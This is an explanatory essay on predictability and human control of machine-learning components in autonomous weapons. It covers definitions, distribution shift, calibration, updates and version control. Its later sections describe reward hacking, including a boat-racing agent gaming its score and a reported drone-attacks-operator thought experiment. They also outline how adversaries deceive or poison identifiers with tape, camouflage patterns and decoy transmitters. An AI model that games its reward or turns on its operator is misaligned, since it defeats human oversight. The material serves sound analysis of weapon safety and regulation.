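# Predictability and human control of learning components in autonomous weapon systems

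## Learning components in an autonomous weapon, and what predictability and control mean

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without a human carrying out those tasks. Such weapons predate the current wave of artificial intelligence. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends American warships against missiles and aircraft, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it (Sari 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Once switched on, it searches for targets, tracks them, fires and checks whether it hit, without operator input during the engagement. Its engineers wrote its rules by hand. Armed forces have mostly used weapons of this type where there are few civilians.

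A growing share of the software in newer weapons consists of learning components, whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulated experience rather than from rules that someone wrote. Sari expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to a wider set of targets in a wider range of places. States are already using weapons that can select targets and apply force without human intervention, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report. The people who build, approve and launch weapons with learning components have to answer for behaviour that no document fully describes. Predictability is how well they can foresee that behaviour, and control is how far they can still direct and limit it.

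### From launch to strike

Armed forces call the steps that lead to an attack the "detect-to-engage" sequence, or the kill chain. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, lists steps that software can take over one by one, such as tracking a target, cueing it to an operator or timing the shot. The US military eventually fielded weapons that combined all of them. Five functions are enough to describe the sequence for most purposes. Manufacturers publish little about how they build each function, so the right-hand column of the table describes common practice and will be wrong for some weapons.

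| Function | What it does | Learned or coded |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Keeps the weapon moving, works out where it is, plans a route | Coded flight control; increasingly learned recognition of terrain and obstacles |
| Detection | Picks out of the sensor data something that deserves a closer look | Coded thresholds in older radar and infrared systems; learned where the sensor is a camera |
| Identification | Classifies the object | Mostly learned for images; often coded where the weapon compares a signal with a stored library |
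| Selection | Settles which of the identified objects to attack | Usually coded filters and rankings that people set in advance |
| Engagement | Permits the attack, steers the final approach, arms the warhead | Coded permission and arming; sometimes learned tracking on the final approach |

Identification and selection are not as clearly separate as they look in a table. Sari finds no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves. The usual assumption is that people define a target profile, which describes the kind of object the weapon may attack, and the weapon then looks for objects that match. The weapon therefore selects individual targets within a category that people have chosen. Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is fully automatic, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, and would rather ask how the operator and the machine divide the work than argue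 over the terms.

Learned components have spread unevenly along this chain. By 2025 Ukrainian forces were flying attack drones with learned image trackers, which keep following a target after jamming has cut the pilot's radio link. The pilot still picks the target, and the tracker handles the final approach. Counts of robots in the field are a poor guide to how far learned components have spread, because a vehicle that a soldier drives by remote control counts the same as one that navigates by itself. For example, cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* reports a statement by President Volodymyr Zelenskyy that Ukrainian forces had taken an enemy position using only ground robots and drones, and that robots had carried out over 22,000 missions at the front in three months.

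In Gaza, software was used at an earlier stage, to recommend targets. According to investigative reporting that cep cites, Israel's Habsora system recommended bombing sites in numbers that human analysts could not match. Sari does not count decision-support tools as autonomous weapons, because they inform a decision to use force but do not apply it. This distinction is sensible in a definition, but basing policy on it is risky. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, warn that a focus on autonomous weapons can leave harmful decision-support systems unexamined simply because a person remains in charge of them.

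A hypothetical loitering munition makes the functions easier to distinguish. This small uncrewed aircraft circles over an area and dives onto a target when it finds one. Its operators set a search area, a time limit and a type of target, in this case military radars. A learned navigator flies the aircraft around the area, and a learned identifier scores each object the sensors detect by how closely it resembles a military radar. A coded engagement gate allows an attack only if it would take place inside the area and within the time limit, and the score is above a set threshold.

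Weapons like the radar hunter already exist. Sari lists the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars, alongside the Phalanx. Choosing radars as the target also keeps the legal question simple for now. The *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists military radars among the objects that are military objectives "by nature". A strike on one is much less likely to hit something civilian than a strike on, for example, a bus that carried soldiers yesterday.

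### Training, frozen models and online learning

Developers train a learning component by adjusting numbers rather than writing rules. The identifier in the radar hunter is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers give it a labelled picture and compare its output with the label. A standard procedure then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the function's outputs are mostly correct, even for new pictures, provided they resemble the ones used in training.

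The navigator can learn without labels. It flies a simulated aircraft and receives a numerical reward for covering the search area and a penalty for crashing, and the training procedure makes actions that led to reward more likely in future. Neither method produces a list of reasons for the component's decisions, so a developer can read every parameter of the identifier and still not know how it will classify a radar under a camouflage net.

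Most developers stop adjusting the model's parameters before the weapon goes into service. The resulting frozen model is repeatable, meaning that the same input gives the same output unless the designers deliberately added randomness. This helps people predict the weapon's behaviour only to a limited extent, because the model almost never receives the same input twice in the field. For example, the sun may have moved, the aircraft may be approaching from another side, or someone may have parked a lorry next to the radar.

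In online learning, the component keeps changing its parameters during use, based on what it encounters. An identifier that learns online could adapt to a new type of radar during a mission, but it would then differ from the version the testers examined.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

No treaty defines an autonomous weapon, and a UN arms conference in November 2026 fell short of a mandate to negotiate a treaty on such weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The closest to a common definition comes from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can "identify,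 select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The description still covers a weapon if a human has set the parameters of the targets, or if the weapon could be used without killing anybody, for instance to destroy equipment.

The group adopted a revised wording in September 2026, in paragraph 25 of its final report. It covers weapons and components "operating together" that are capable of carrying out the same three tasks, with deadly results, without a human operator intervening. According to the United Nations transcript of the session, the Chair explained before the adoption that the capability test applies to the whole phrase, regardless of the purpose a system was designed for or its primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function but did not adopt them.

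The Chair also distinguished between planners determining a specific group of targets themselves, such as one particular formation they have identified, and planners naming a category and leaving the system to determine which objects in it to attack. In the second case, the weapon falls within the characterisation. The radar hunter therefore falls within it, because "military radars in this area" is a category.

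A test based on capability is broad. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the older language of functional integration would have excluded the station. Under the new wording, a sensor could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it might feed the weapon's targeting. The Chair told delegates that the two phrases mean the same thing, but Sari doubts it. The dispute matters to engineers as well as lawyers because different sensors and processors in a network may contribute to each attack. It may not be possible to say in advance which combination makes up the weapon, and a system's behaviour is hard to predict when its boundaries change.

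The United States has its own definition in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further operator input. The directive expressly includes weapons that operators can override. Its definition leaves out "identify" and has no requirement about loss of life.

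The two definitions give the same answer for the radar hunter. They may give different answers for a weapon that could choose its own targets but whose owners intend to use it only against targets they have already picked. The American directive also defines a semi-autonomous weapon, which Sari quotes as one "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The directive thus defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what their owners intend, so the weapon just described seems to fit both categories. The UN Chair's reading avoids this overlap because it doesn't take intention into account.

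Neither definition mentions learning, and the Pentagon left it out deliberately. The US paper *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), written for the UN talks, explains that the US definitions depend on whether people can rely on a weapon to select and engage targets, not on how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is. Conn and her co-authors also treat autonomy and AI as separate matters. For example, an anti-personnel mine acts with no human and no AI, while a robot's uncontroversial path planner may well contain a learned part. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) objects that treaties and principles do not distinguish conventional autonomous weapons from those that run on modern AI, which may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. The two positions are compatible, because people need to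 know how a weapon is engineered to predict what it will do next, but not to set a rule about who is responsible for an attack.

### Predictability, reliability and understandability

Reliability and predictability are different properties, though writers often conflate them. Reliability is how often a weapon does what its designers built it to do under stated conditions. Those conditions (place, weather, objects, interference) make up its operating envelope. Predictability is how well the people responsible can foresee what the weapon will do, and with what effects, in the circumstances of its use.

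Suppose the radar hunter's identifier correctly labels 980 of 1,000 test objects, so its reliability over that set is 98 per cent. Suppose also that all 20 mistakes fall among the 40 objects photographed in snow. The identifier is then right half the time in snow and every time in other conditions. A commander who knows this can predict the weapon's behaviour fairly well and decide not to launch it in snow, but one who knows only the average can say little about how it will perform on the next mission.

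If the mistakes fall at random instead, nobody can tell beforehand which object the identifier will get wrong, or whether it will pass over a radar or attack a water tower. If it judges 50 objects in a search area, and each judgement is independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Conversely, a gun that always shoots a metre to the left is entirely predictable but useless.

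Holland Michel (2020) considers understandability alongside predictability in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if it does so for reasons they can follow. Holland Michel asks how much of each a weapon needs in a given instance of use, so the answer could differ between a missile defence gun at sea and a drone over a town.

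A weapon can be easy to understand but hard to predict, or the reverse. Anyone can understand a landmine, but the soldier who lays it cannot foresee who will step on it. The radar hunter's identifier might behave the same way in trial after trial while its own developers cannot say which features of the picture it responds to. They could then predict what it will do only by extrapolating from the trials, and could not tell where the extrapolation would fail. Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox*, drawing on Holland Michel, describes systems that behave predictably in simulation but unexpectedly in the field, where adversaries use deception and conditions change.

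Specialists also distinguish technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability concerns whether a component will perform as well in use as it did in testing. Operational predictability concerns the weapon's particular actions, including where it will fly and what it will meet and strike. The radar hunter could perform exactly as tested and still be operationally unpredictable. If it searched forty square kilometres for two hours and made no mistakes, it might still attack a radar whose position and surroundings its operators did not know at launch. Some of this uncertainty comes with the weapon's purpose, because operators who could list every action in advance would hardly need it to search.

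Better training or more testing can therefore improve technical predictability without improving operational predictability. A smaller search area or a shorter flight is the obvious way to improve operational predictability, because the weapon then encounters fewer situations.

### Control, and where the human stands

UN negotiators use the phrase "human judgement and control" for the human role that keeps a weapon's use and effects lawful. Many scholars and campaigners prefer the older "meaningful human control". Neither phrase requires a person to fire the weapon manually, and people exercise much of this control before launch, when they decide where the weapon may go and for how long. The measures in the December 2025 draft include limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and a way to deactivate the weapon in good time. The draft would also bar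 a system from significantly modifying its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning" (online learning).

Control of that sort depends on predictability, since a limit is only as effective as the forecast it is based on. The December draft makes the same connection by calling for those responsible for a weapon to be able to anticipate its effects adequately. However, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) records that negotiators dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the final report.

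Discussions of control during the flight usually distinguish three levels of human involvement, which Bonnie Docherty set out in a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only when a person commands it. With a human on the loop, it can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it attacks with no human involvement after launch.

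Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) equates "human in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, so the term covers "fire and forget" missiles, which fly unaided once a person has aimed them at a chosen target. Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although many people believe that American policy does.

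The radar hunter can operate with a human in, on or out of the loop, using the same navigator and the same identifier. If it has a radio link and the gate waits for a person's approval, the human is in the loop. Changing one setting, so that the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects within ten seconds, puts the human on the loop. If the link is jammed and the gate is set to carry on regardless, the human is out of the loop. On the UN Chair's reading, the munition is autonomous in all three cases, because it remains capable of attacking alone whichever setting its operators choose.

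An operator's position in the loop also doesn't show how much they know. An operator who must approve every strike is fully in the loop, but has little to judge by if they see only a score of 0.97 and a blurred picture. Someone who launches a munition over a stretch of desert that is empty except for one known radar may foresee the outcome far better, despite having no say after launch.

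## Why a trained component can behave unexpectedly

When a frozen model surprises people, the cause is either something in the inputs it receives in the field or an unnoticed effect of its training. An average test score is a poor predictor of either, because it summarises performance on one set of inputs, which developers have often gathered in the same places as the training data.

### How the mix of objects changes what an alert means

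A frozen model can surprise its users even when every object is familiar and the model performs exactly as it did in testing. Suppose the radar hunter's identifier flags 95 per cent of radars and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other objects. In a stretch of desert, one object in 20 is a radar. For every 20 objects, the identifier produces on average 0.95 correct alerts and 0.19 false ones (19 × 0.01), so about 83 per cent of its alerts are correct (0.95 ÷ 1.14).

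Its operators then send it over the outskirts of a town, where one object in 200 is a radar. For every 200 objects, it now produces on average 0.95 correct alerts and 199 × 0.01 = 1.99 false ones, so only about 32 per cent of its alerts are right. The component is unchanged, but the base rate, the share of objects that are radars, is different in the new location.

The identifier's average score is higher near the town, even though its alerts are less reliable there. It classifies 98.8 per cent of all objects correctly in the desert and 99.0 per cent near the town, because most of the extra objects are easy ones that it correctly ignores. To judge how far to trust an alert, a commander needs an estimate of how many other objects the search area contains, which no test of the identifier can provide.

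### Distribution shift

The two error rates may not hold in the field either. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component was trained on and the data it meets in use. The input might be a familiar vehicle at dusk, under a net or with its turret blown off. It might also be a decoy, or a type of vehicle that did not exist when developers collected their pictures. The output still takes the same form, either no detection or a class from the list the developers chose. Unless they included a "none of these" option, a new kind of mobile crane will be labelled as one of the listed classes if the component detects it.

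In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) measured how much bad conditions affect software that finds people in drone photographs for search and rescue. They trained three detectors of different designs on two public collections of clear daylight pictures. They fixed each detector's alert threshold on clean pictures, as a team in the field would have to, and then altered the test pictures to imitate nine conditions, such as smoke, rain and low light, at three strengths. On one of the collections, rain made the detectors miss at most 11 per cent of the people they would otherwise have found. At the strongest low-light setting, which left about a twentieth of the light and corresponds to a dim dusk, all three detectors found no one in either collection. In 300 real photographs taken at night, the software found 2 of 759 people.

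It is easy to predict that darkness will be a problem, but harder to predict how much each condition will matter. At full strength, simulated smoke and simulated dust left the pictures with nearly the same contrast, yet one detector still found 39 per cent of the people through smoke and only 6 per cent through dust. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that these failures also give the operator no warning, because a picture in which the software has missed everyone looks the same as one with nobody in it.

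In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, describe a comparable experiment on military vehicles. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged vehicle and tested it on 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles from seven of those types. Its score fell from 86.6 out of 100 without camouflage to 56.8 with it, on a measure that combines naming the vehicle correctly with locating it accurately. Most of the vehicles were close to the camera and plainly visible. The detector mainly struggled to tell similar types apart once branches or netting covered the details.

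Stein and colleagues then used image-generating software to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures, which raised the score to 69.9 and recovered a little under half of the loss. They could do this because they knew which change to prepare for. They tested one detector on a small set of ground-level photographs, so the scores will not apply directly to a munition that views targets from the air.

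Shift can also arise from how developers test a model. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* describes developers who train a model on many kinds of terrain but check and adjust it only in temperate Europe. Each adjustment makes the model fit Europe a little better, but it may get worse in other places even though they were in the training data.

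### Accidental cues

Training strengthens a component's reliance on any pattern that separates the labelled examples, whether or not the pattern has anything to do with the object. If the developers photographed all their radars on concrete and all their lorries on grass, concrete identifies a radar in those pictures as well as an antenna does. The component may then classify a lorry parked on concrete as a radar. Test pictures from the same collection won't reveal this problem, because they have the same backgrounds.

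Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how much networks rely on the vehicle itself when they identify vehicles in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. SAR builds images of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. For over 25 years the standard test has been MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles, on which modern networks score about 99 per cent. Shaya blanked out a large square in the middle of every image, removing the vehicle and leaving a thin frame of bare ground, and trained a network on what remained. The network named the missing vehicle correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

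Researchers had noticed this weakness of MSTAR by 2004, so Shaya repeated the test on ATRNet-STAR. This newer and much larger collection covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. With the vehicle removed from the images, the network still scored 63 per cent, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. Shaya then trained networks on two simple scenes and tested them on three cluttered ones.

| What the network received | Correct on new images of the training scenes | Correct in new scenes |
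|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the new scenes, the network did better without the background than with it, so the background was misleading. But even the network that received only the vehicle was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Background cues therefore explain part of the collapse, and other differences between the scenes must explain the rest. A network could reach the figure of 96.8 per cent by relying on the vehicle, the ground or some mixture of both, so none of this can be inferred from that figure.

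The viewing angle can also become an accidental cue. In another of Shaya's experiments, the network trained on 30 vehicle types seen from both a shallow and a steep angle, and on ten types seen only from the shallow one. It correctly identified 9 per cent of the steep-angle images of those ten types, compared with 22 per cent when it had trained on no steep images. It misidentified nearly 90 per cent of them as one of the other 30 types, apparently because it had learned to treat a steep view as evidence for those types. It was right about 69 per cent of the time on the 30 types at the steep angle, so it would have seemed fairly competent at that angle to a user.

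### Overconfident scores

Operators can rely on low scores to reveal such errors only if the scores are calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) illustrates calibration with predictions that score 0.8, of which about 80 per cent should be correct. The usual way of calculating scores doesn't guarantee this. A typical classifier computes a raw number for each class and converts these numbers into scores that add up to one. If the raw numbers are 6.0 for "radar" and 2.5 for "other", the score for "radar" is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻³·⁵), or 0.97. If they are 1.0 and −2.5, the score is again 0.97, because it depends only on the difference between them. An object that resembles nothing in the training data can therefore score as highly as a typical radar.

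Calibration can also fail just because the weapon has moved. In the base-rate example, 0.83 would be the correct score for an alert in the desert, but the same alert near the town should score 0.32.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined calibration in 16 image models, half of them pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures. They attached a simple classifier to each model, trained it to label overhead scenes using four image collections, and then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. Average accuracy fell from 84 per cent on clean images to 34 per cent under moderate cloud and 15 per cent under the heaviest. Low accuracy is unavoidable when solid cloud hides the ground, but the models' confidence did not fall enough to match. Confidence and accuracy differed by about 4 percentage points on average on clean images, and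 by 32 to 82 points under the heaviest cloud, depending on the model.

The models' calibration ranking on clean images had almost no relation to their ranking under cloud (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order), so a buyer could not have avoided this problem by choosing the model that was best calibrated on clean images. Passing the least confident predictions to a person did not solve it either, because many of the wrong predictions were confident.

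*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), however, found that recent image models tend to be underconfident on familiar data and better calibrated than older models when conditions change. Lehmann and colleagues found the worst overconfidence in models pretrained on satellite imagery, so the results may differ because the studies tested different models and images. Developers can rescale a model's confidence scores to fit familiar data, but both studies found that this correction helps less as conditions move away from that data. *Beyond Overconfidence* found that it made calibration worse in extreme cases.

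Better confidence scores would help only with objects the software has detected, because a missed object gets no score. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments with road scenes that distribution shift harms detectors mainly by making them miss objects.

### Deliberate deception

An enemy can look for ways to cause the kinds of errors that weather and clutter cause by accident. Researchers call objects, images or signals adversarial inputs when someone has altered them to make a model give the wrong output. The alteration may be crude. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an experiment in which researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign to make the 3 look more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph.

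Attackers can calculate other alterations. Developers use a procedure to work out how to adjust a model's parameters to reduce an error, and an attacker can use the same procedure to work out how to adjust a picture to increase one. The attacker may not need a copy of the model. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), vehicle patterns designed against one detector reduced the detection scores of others by at least 47 per cent. Keeping a weapon's software secret therefore gives only limited protection.

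An average error rate is an especially poor guide to how a component will perform against an enemy, because it assumes that nobody is choosing inputs to cause errors. An identifier that errs on 2 per cent of test objects might err almost every time against an enemy who has found one reliable weakness. Every munition of that type carries the same frozen model, so the same trick may well work on all of them.

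### Rewards that miss the intent

The radar hunter's navigator learned by trial and reward, which creates a different kind of problem. Developers cannot write "search this area properly" as a number, so they reward something they can measure. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology uses the term "failures of specification" for cases where a system pursues "something subtly different from what the designer or operator intended" (quoted in OODA Loop, *AI Accidents Framework from the Georgetown University CSET*, 2021).

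Suppose the developers divide the search area into 100 squares. The navigator earns one point for each square the camera views and loses 500 points for a crash. A low, careful flight covers 60 squares with a 2 per cent risk of crashing, so it averages 60 − 10 = 50 points. A high flight covers all 100 squares with a 0.5 per cent risk, so it averages 100 − 2.5 = 97.5 points. Training therefore favours flying high, where a radar may occupy too few pixels for the identifier to recognise it. Given ordinary flight data, the navigator produces a smooth, safe and complete route on which the weapon finds nothing.

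The test score doesn't show the problem because it is the same flawed measure, so the rise from 50 to 97.5 looks like progress. Once somebody noticed, the developers could add a penalty for height, but that would close only that loophole.

Most of the clear examples of unexpected behavior come from games. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for scoring points. The program learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which scored more than finishing the race. The best-known military example is a thought experiment that news outlets reported in 2023 as a real simulation, in which an American drone attacked its own operator for getting in the way of its mission. The Air Force clarified the next day that it was a thought experiment. Real military cases may exist, but *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (Cummings,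 2026) points out that armed forces do not readily share such problems.

### "Known unknowns"

In the UNIDIR study *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) argues that an autonomous system depends on data that are complete, accurate and similar to the data its developers used, and that war makes such data hard to collect. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists the most common problems as missing data, poor data, false data and a mismatch between development and deployment. According to Holland Michel, the resulting failures are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

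The first half of the claim is mostly arithmetic, because even a small error rate makes a mistake almost certain over enough judgements. The second half needs qualifying, because people can foresee many kinds of failure, and the experiments on darkness, camouflage and backgrounds measured several of them. But no one can list every combination of object, background, light and damage that will produce an error.

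In an example from Popular Science, soldiers can watch for a camera confusing trees with civilians if testing has revealed that error. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for a group of people, and no test included radiators, they have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting.

Self-driving cars offer some evidence of how much designers fail to anticipate. Cummings sorted crashes reported in California in 2023 into four groups. In half of them, another vehicle ran into the back of a self-driving car that had braked hard, possibly for an obstacle that did not exist. A further 33 per cent followed unexpected actions by other people. Missed obstacles accounted for 10 per cent and bad planning for 7 per cent, and according to Cummings, designers had anticipated only these two groups. The rear-end group is based on an inference, and human drivers are also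 hit from behind in about 30 per cent of their crashes, so some of these cases may have been ordinary collisions. The figures do not show whether self-driving cars are more or less safe than human drivers.

Known unknowns make it harder to assign responsibility. Spazian and colleagues note that it may be impossible to hold people responsible for a specific fault that nobody could have anticipated. Yet everyone knows that autonomous systems fail, and that knowledge might be a reason to expect harm.

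### Whether larger models solve the problem

Larger models and more varied training data can reduce these failures, but they don't eliminate them. A model trained on a vast range of pictures is more likely to have met snow, nets and cranes already. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, cites work in which larger models and more varied data improved results on both familiar and unfamiliar images. However, it concludes that substantial losses in performance persist, particularly where data are scarce, and gives the military domain as an example. More varied training data also cannot guarantee coverage of what a weapon will meet, because developers still have to guess what that will be.

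Several of the experiments above included broadly pretrained models. The detector that lost 30 points to camouflage had been trained on four large general collections before it was trained on the 360 military photographs. Shaya found that SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, depended more on the background than a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Both scored 99.1 per cent on MSTAR, but with the vehicle removed SARATR-X still scored 79 per cent and the other network 73. In new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8 per cent and the other network 22.8. The benchmark's official results reverse that ranking, so only the failure of both is well established. Lehmann and colleagues found that models pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery were no more accurate on clean images than general ones, and became more overconfident under shift.

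These experiments tested only models of modest size, not the largest general models of late 2026, which might cope much better with an unusual picture. But a small munition would struggle to carry the computers that such a model needs, and an enemy could jam a radio link to computers elsewhere.

Greater size also does less about causes other than a shortage of training pictures. An enemy can study a large model just as well as a small one, and a more capable learner may be better at finding a loophole in its reward. Base rates remain a problem too. If a better identifier wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of other objects instead of 1 per cent, about 83 per cent of its alerts near the town would be right, as in the desert before. If its owners then trusted it in an area with one radar among 2,000 objects, the figure would fall back to 32 per cent.

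## Learning and updates after a weapon is fielded

A frozen model can fail in all these ways, but the software of a weapon in service also changes. A component may learn during a mission, its developers may retrain it between missions, or a supplier may replace it. Each change puts some earlier test results out of date, and the people responsible for the weapon have much less chance to inspect some changes than others.

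### Learning during a mission

Online learning needs corrections, but there is nobody on board to label images. Instead, the component can treat its own confident outputs as correct. Suppose the radar hunter's identifier gives a water tower a score of 0.9 for "radar". The training procedure treats "radar" as the correct label and adjusts the parameters until the tower scores 0.95, which also raises the scores of similar towers.

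A second sensor can supply better labels. If a receiver picks up radar signals coming from the object in the picture, the object is probably a radar. But an enemy who knew this could fit cheap transmitters to ordinary lorries and so train the identifier to score lorries as radars. The effects can last for the rest of the flight if the model learns online, whereas with a frozen model they end when the transmitters are switched off.

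Engineers use "drift" both for gradual change in a model that is still learning and for a gradual shift in real-world conditions away from those a fixed model was trained on. The latter is distribution shift spread over time. If the model has changed, its owners can stop the learning and go back to a known version, but if conditions have changed, they need new training data.

Officials cannot approve changes that a weapon's learning component makes in flight. They can approve only the learning procedure and any limits on how far it may change the parameters, and they must do so before launch. Tests of the identifier then apply only to the version that was launched, although tests of the coded engagement gate, the airframe and the warhead remain valid. In *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 studies, Cools and Maathuis (2024) describe autonomous weapons as adapting over time through self-learning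 and call for continuous validation of their reliability, which is hard to do when the weapon learns during use.

Online learning can also make copies of the same weapon diverge. If 200 radar-hunting munitions take off with identical software, find no targets and fly home, they may return with 200 different versions of the component that identifies targets. Repeating a 1,000-object test for each would take 200,000 judgements, and the results would be out of date once the munitions flew and learned again. A munition that attacks destroys the only copy of the parameters that led to the strike, unless it transmitted a record first.

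Control systems that adjust themselves in flight are older than machine learning. The third X-15, an American rocket plane, had one that continually adjusted its own sensitivity to suit the conditions, and it worked on dozens of flights. On 15 November 1967 the aircraft went into a spin. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered, but the control system then began to oscillate and failed to reduce its own sensitivity. The aircraft broke up and Adams died. That system adjusted a few numbers, compared with the millions in an image identifier.

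### Retraining between missions

In retraining, people collect and label new data, developers adjust the parameters on the ground, and crews load the result as a new frozen model. All copies of a version are identical, and the armed force can test that version and refuse to release it. Raw data is plentiful. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, had collected about two million hours of footage. People still have to label any footage that developers use.

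Retraining can damage skills that the developers meant to leave alone, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. An identifier with only two parameters can illustrate this. It adds 0.9 to an object's score for the outline of a heavy vehicle and 0.1 for a dish antenna. A mobile radar has both and scores 1.0, while an ordinary lorry scores 0.9. The threshold for attack is 0.8, so the weapon attacks lorries too.

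The developers retrain the identifier on lorries alone, with 0 as the correct score. Lorries have no dish, so the procedure changes only the outline parameter, lowering it to 0. Every lorry now scores 0, but the radar scores 0.1, so the weapon ignores it.

If the developers mix radars into the new data, the procedure has to find values that suit both kinds of object, here 0 for the outline and 1.0 for the dish. In a real identifier, many kinds of object share the same parameters, so nobody can work out on paper which old skills further training will impair. Developers therefore often keep old examples to mix in with the new data, but this protects only the skills those examples represent.

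Strictly speaking, retraining the identifier invalidates all its earlier test results, because any of its parameters may have changed. It also invalidates the results of whole-weapon trials that depended on the identifier's outputs. Test results for components that work independently of the identifier remain valid.

### Replacement by the supplier

A supplier may deliver a new identifier, or a compressed version of the old one that runs on a cheaper chip. The supplier's engineers choose what to change, and the buyer, who often knows less about the change, decides whether to accept it. At the UN talks in September 2026, Türkiye stated that nothing in the group's report should be read as requiring states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to the United Nations transcript. A buyer without access to these has to test the new component by giving it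 inputs and checking its outputs.

Replacing one component can also invalidate tests of components that haven't changed. Suppose the old identifier gave typical radars a score of 0.95, and the armed force set the gate's threshold at 0.9 for that identifier. If the new identifier is just as good at telling radars from lorries but gives typical radars 0.85, the gate will hardly ever permit an attack. If it gives many lorries 0.92, the gate will permit attacks on them. In both cases the gate's code still passes its tests, but the armed force has to choose the threshold again and repeat the trials of the whole weapon. A new camera can cause similar problems for an unchanged identifier, because its pictures may differ from those used in training.

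### An enemy that adapts within weeks

Freezing a model fixes its behaviour, but predictability also depends on the circumstances of use, which an enemy tries to change. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a US House subcommittee in March 2024 that troops in Ukraine had to reprogram or replace a radio after about three months, and that a new weapon was most effective for about two weeks before countermeasures appeared. He said Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, hit its targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, and 6 per cent of the time six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming.

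Excalibur has no learning component, so these figures show what can happen to any fixed design. A commander who kept planning with the original rate would have expected more than eleven times as many hits as the shells achieved. Under those conditions, an old test report can be a worse guide than a short test of a recently updated model. Slow approval can also make an update out of date before it is fielded. If the enemy changes its camouflage every two weeks, and retraining, testing and approval take three weeks, each new version will be trained for camouflage the enemy no longer uses.

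This is a good argument for retraining between missions but a weaker one for online learning, because two weeks is a long time compared with a two-hour flight. The case for online learning is stronger where conditions such as jamming change during the mission, or where a weapon stays out of contact for months, as an underwater vehicle might.

The two errors also put different people at risk. An outdated identifier that misses radars under new netting is mainly a military problem, and its owners can stop relying on it. A hurried update may do more harm by endangering civilians. If most of the netted objects in the new training data are radars, the identifier may learn to treat netting as a sign of a radar and then classify a farmer's netted machinery as a radar.

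### Controlling which version flies

To prevent a model from changing in flight, engineers can store its parameters in memory that the weapon's software cannot write to. At start-up, a program calculates a hash (a short fingerprint) of the parameter file and compares it with that of the approved version. If they differ, the weapon does not launch.

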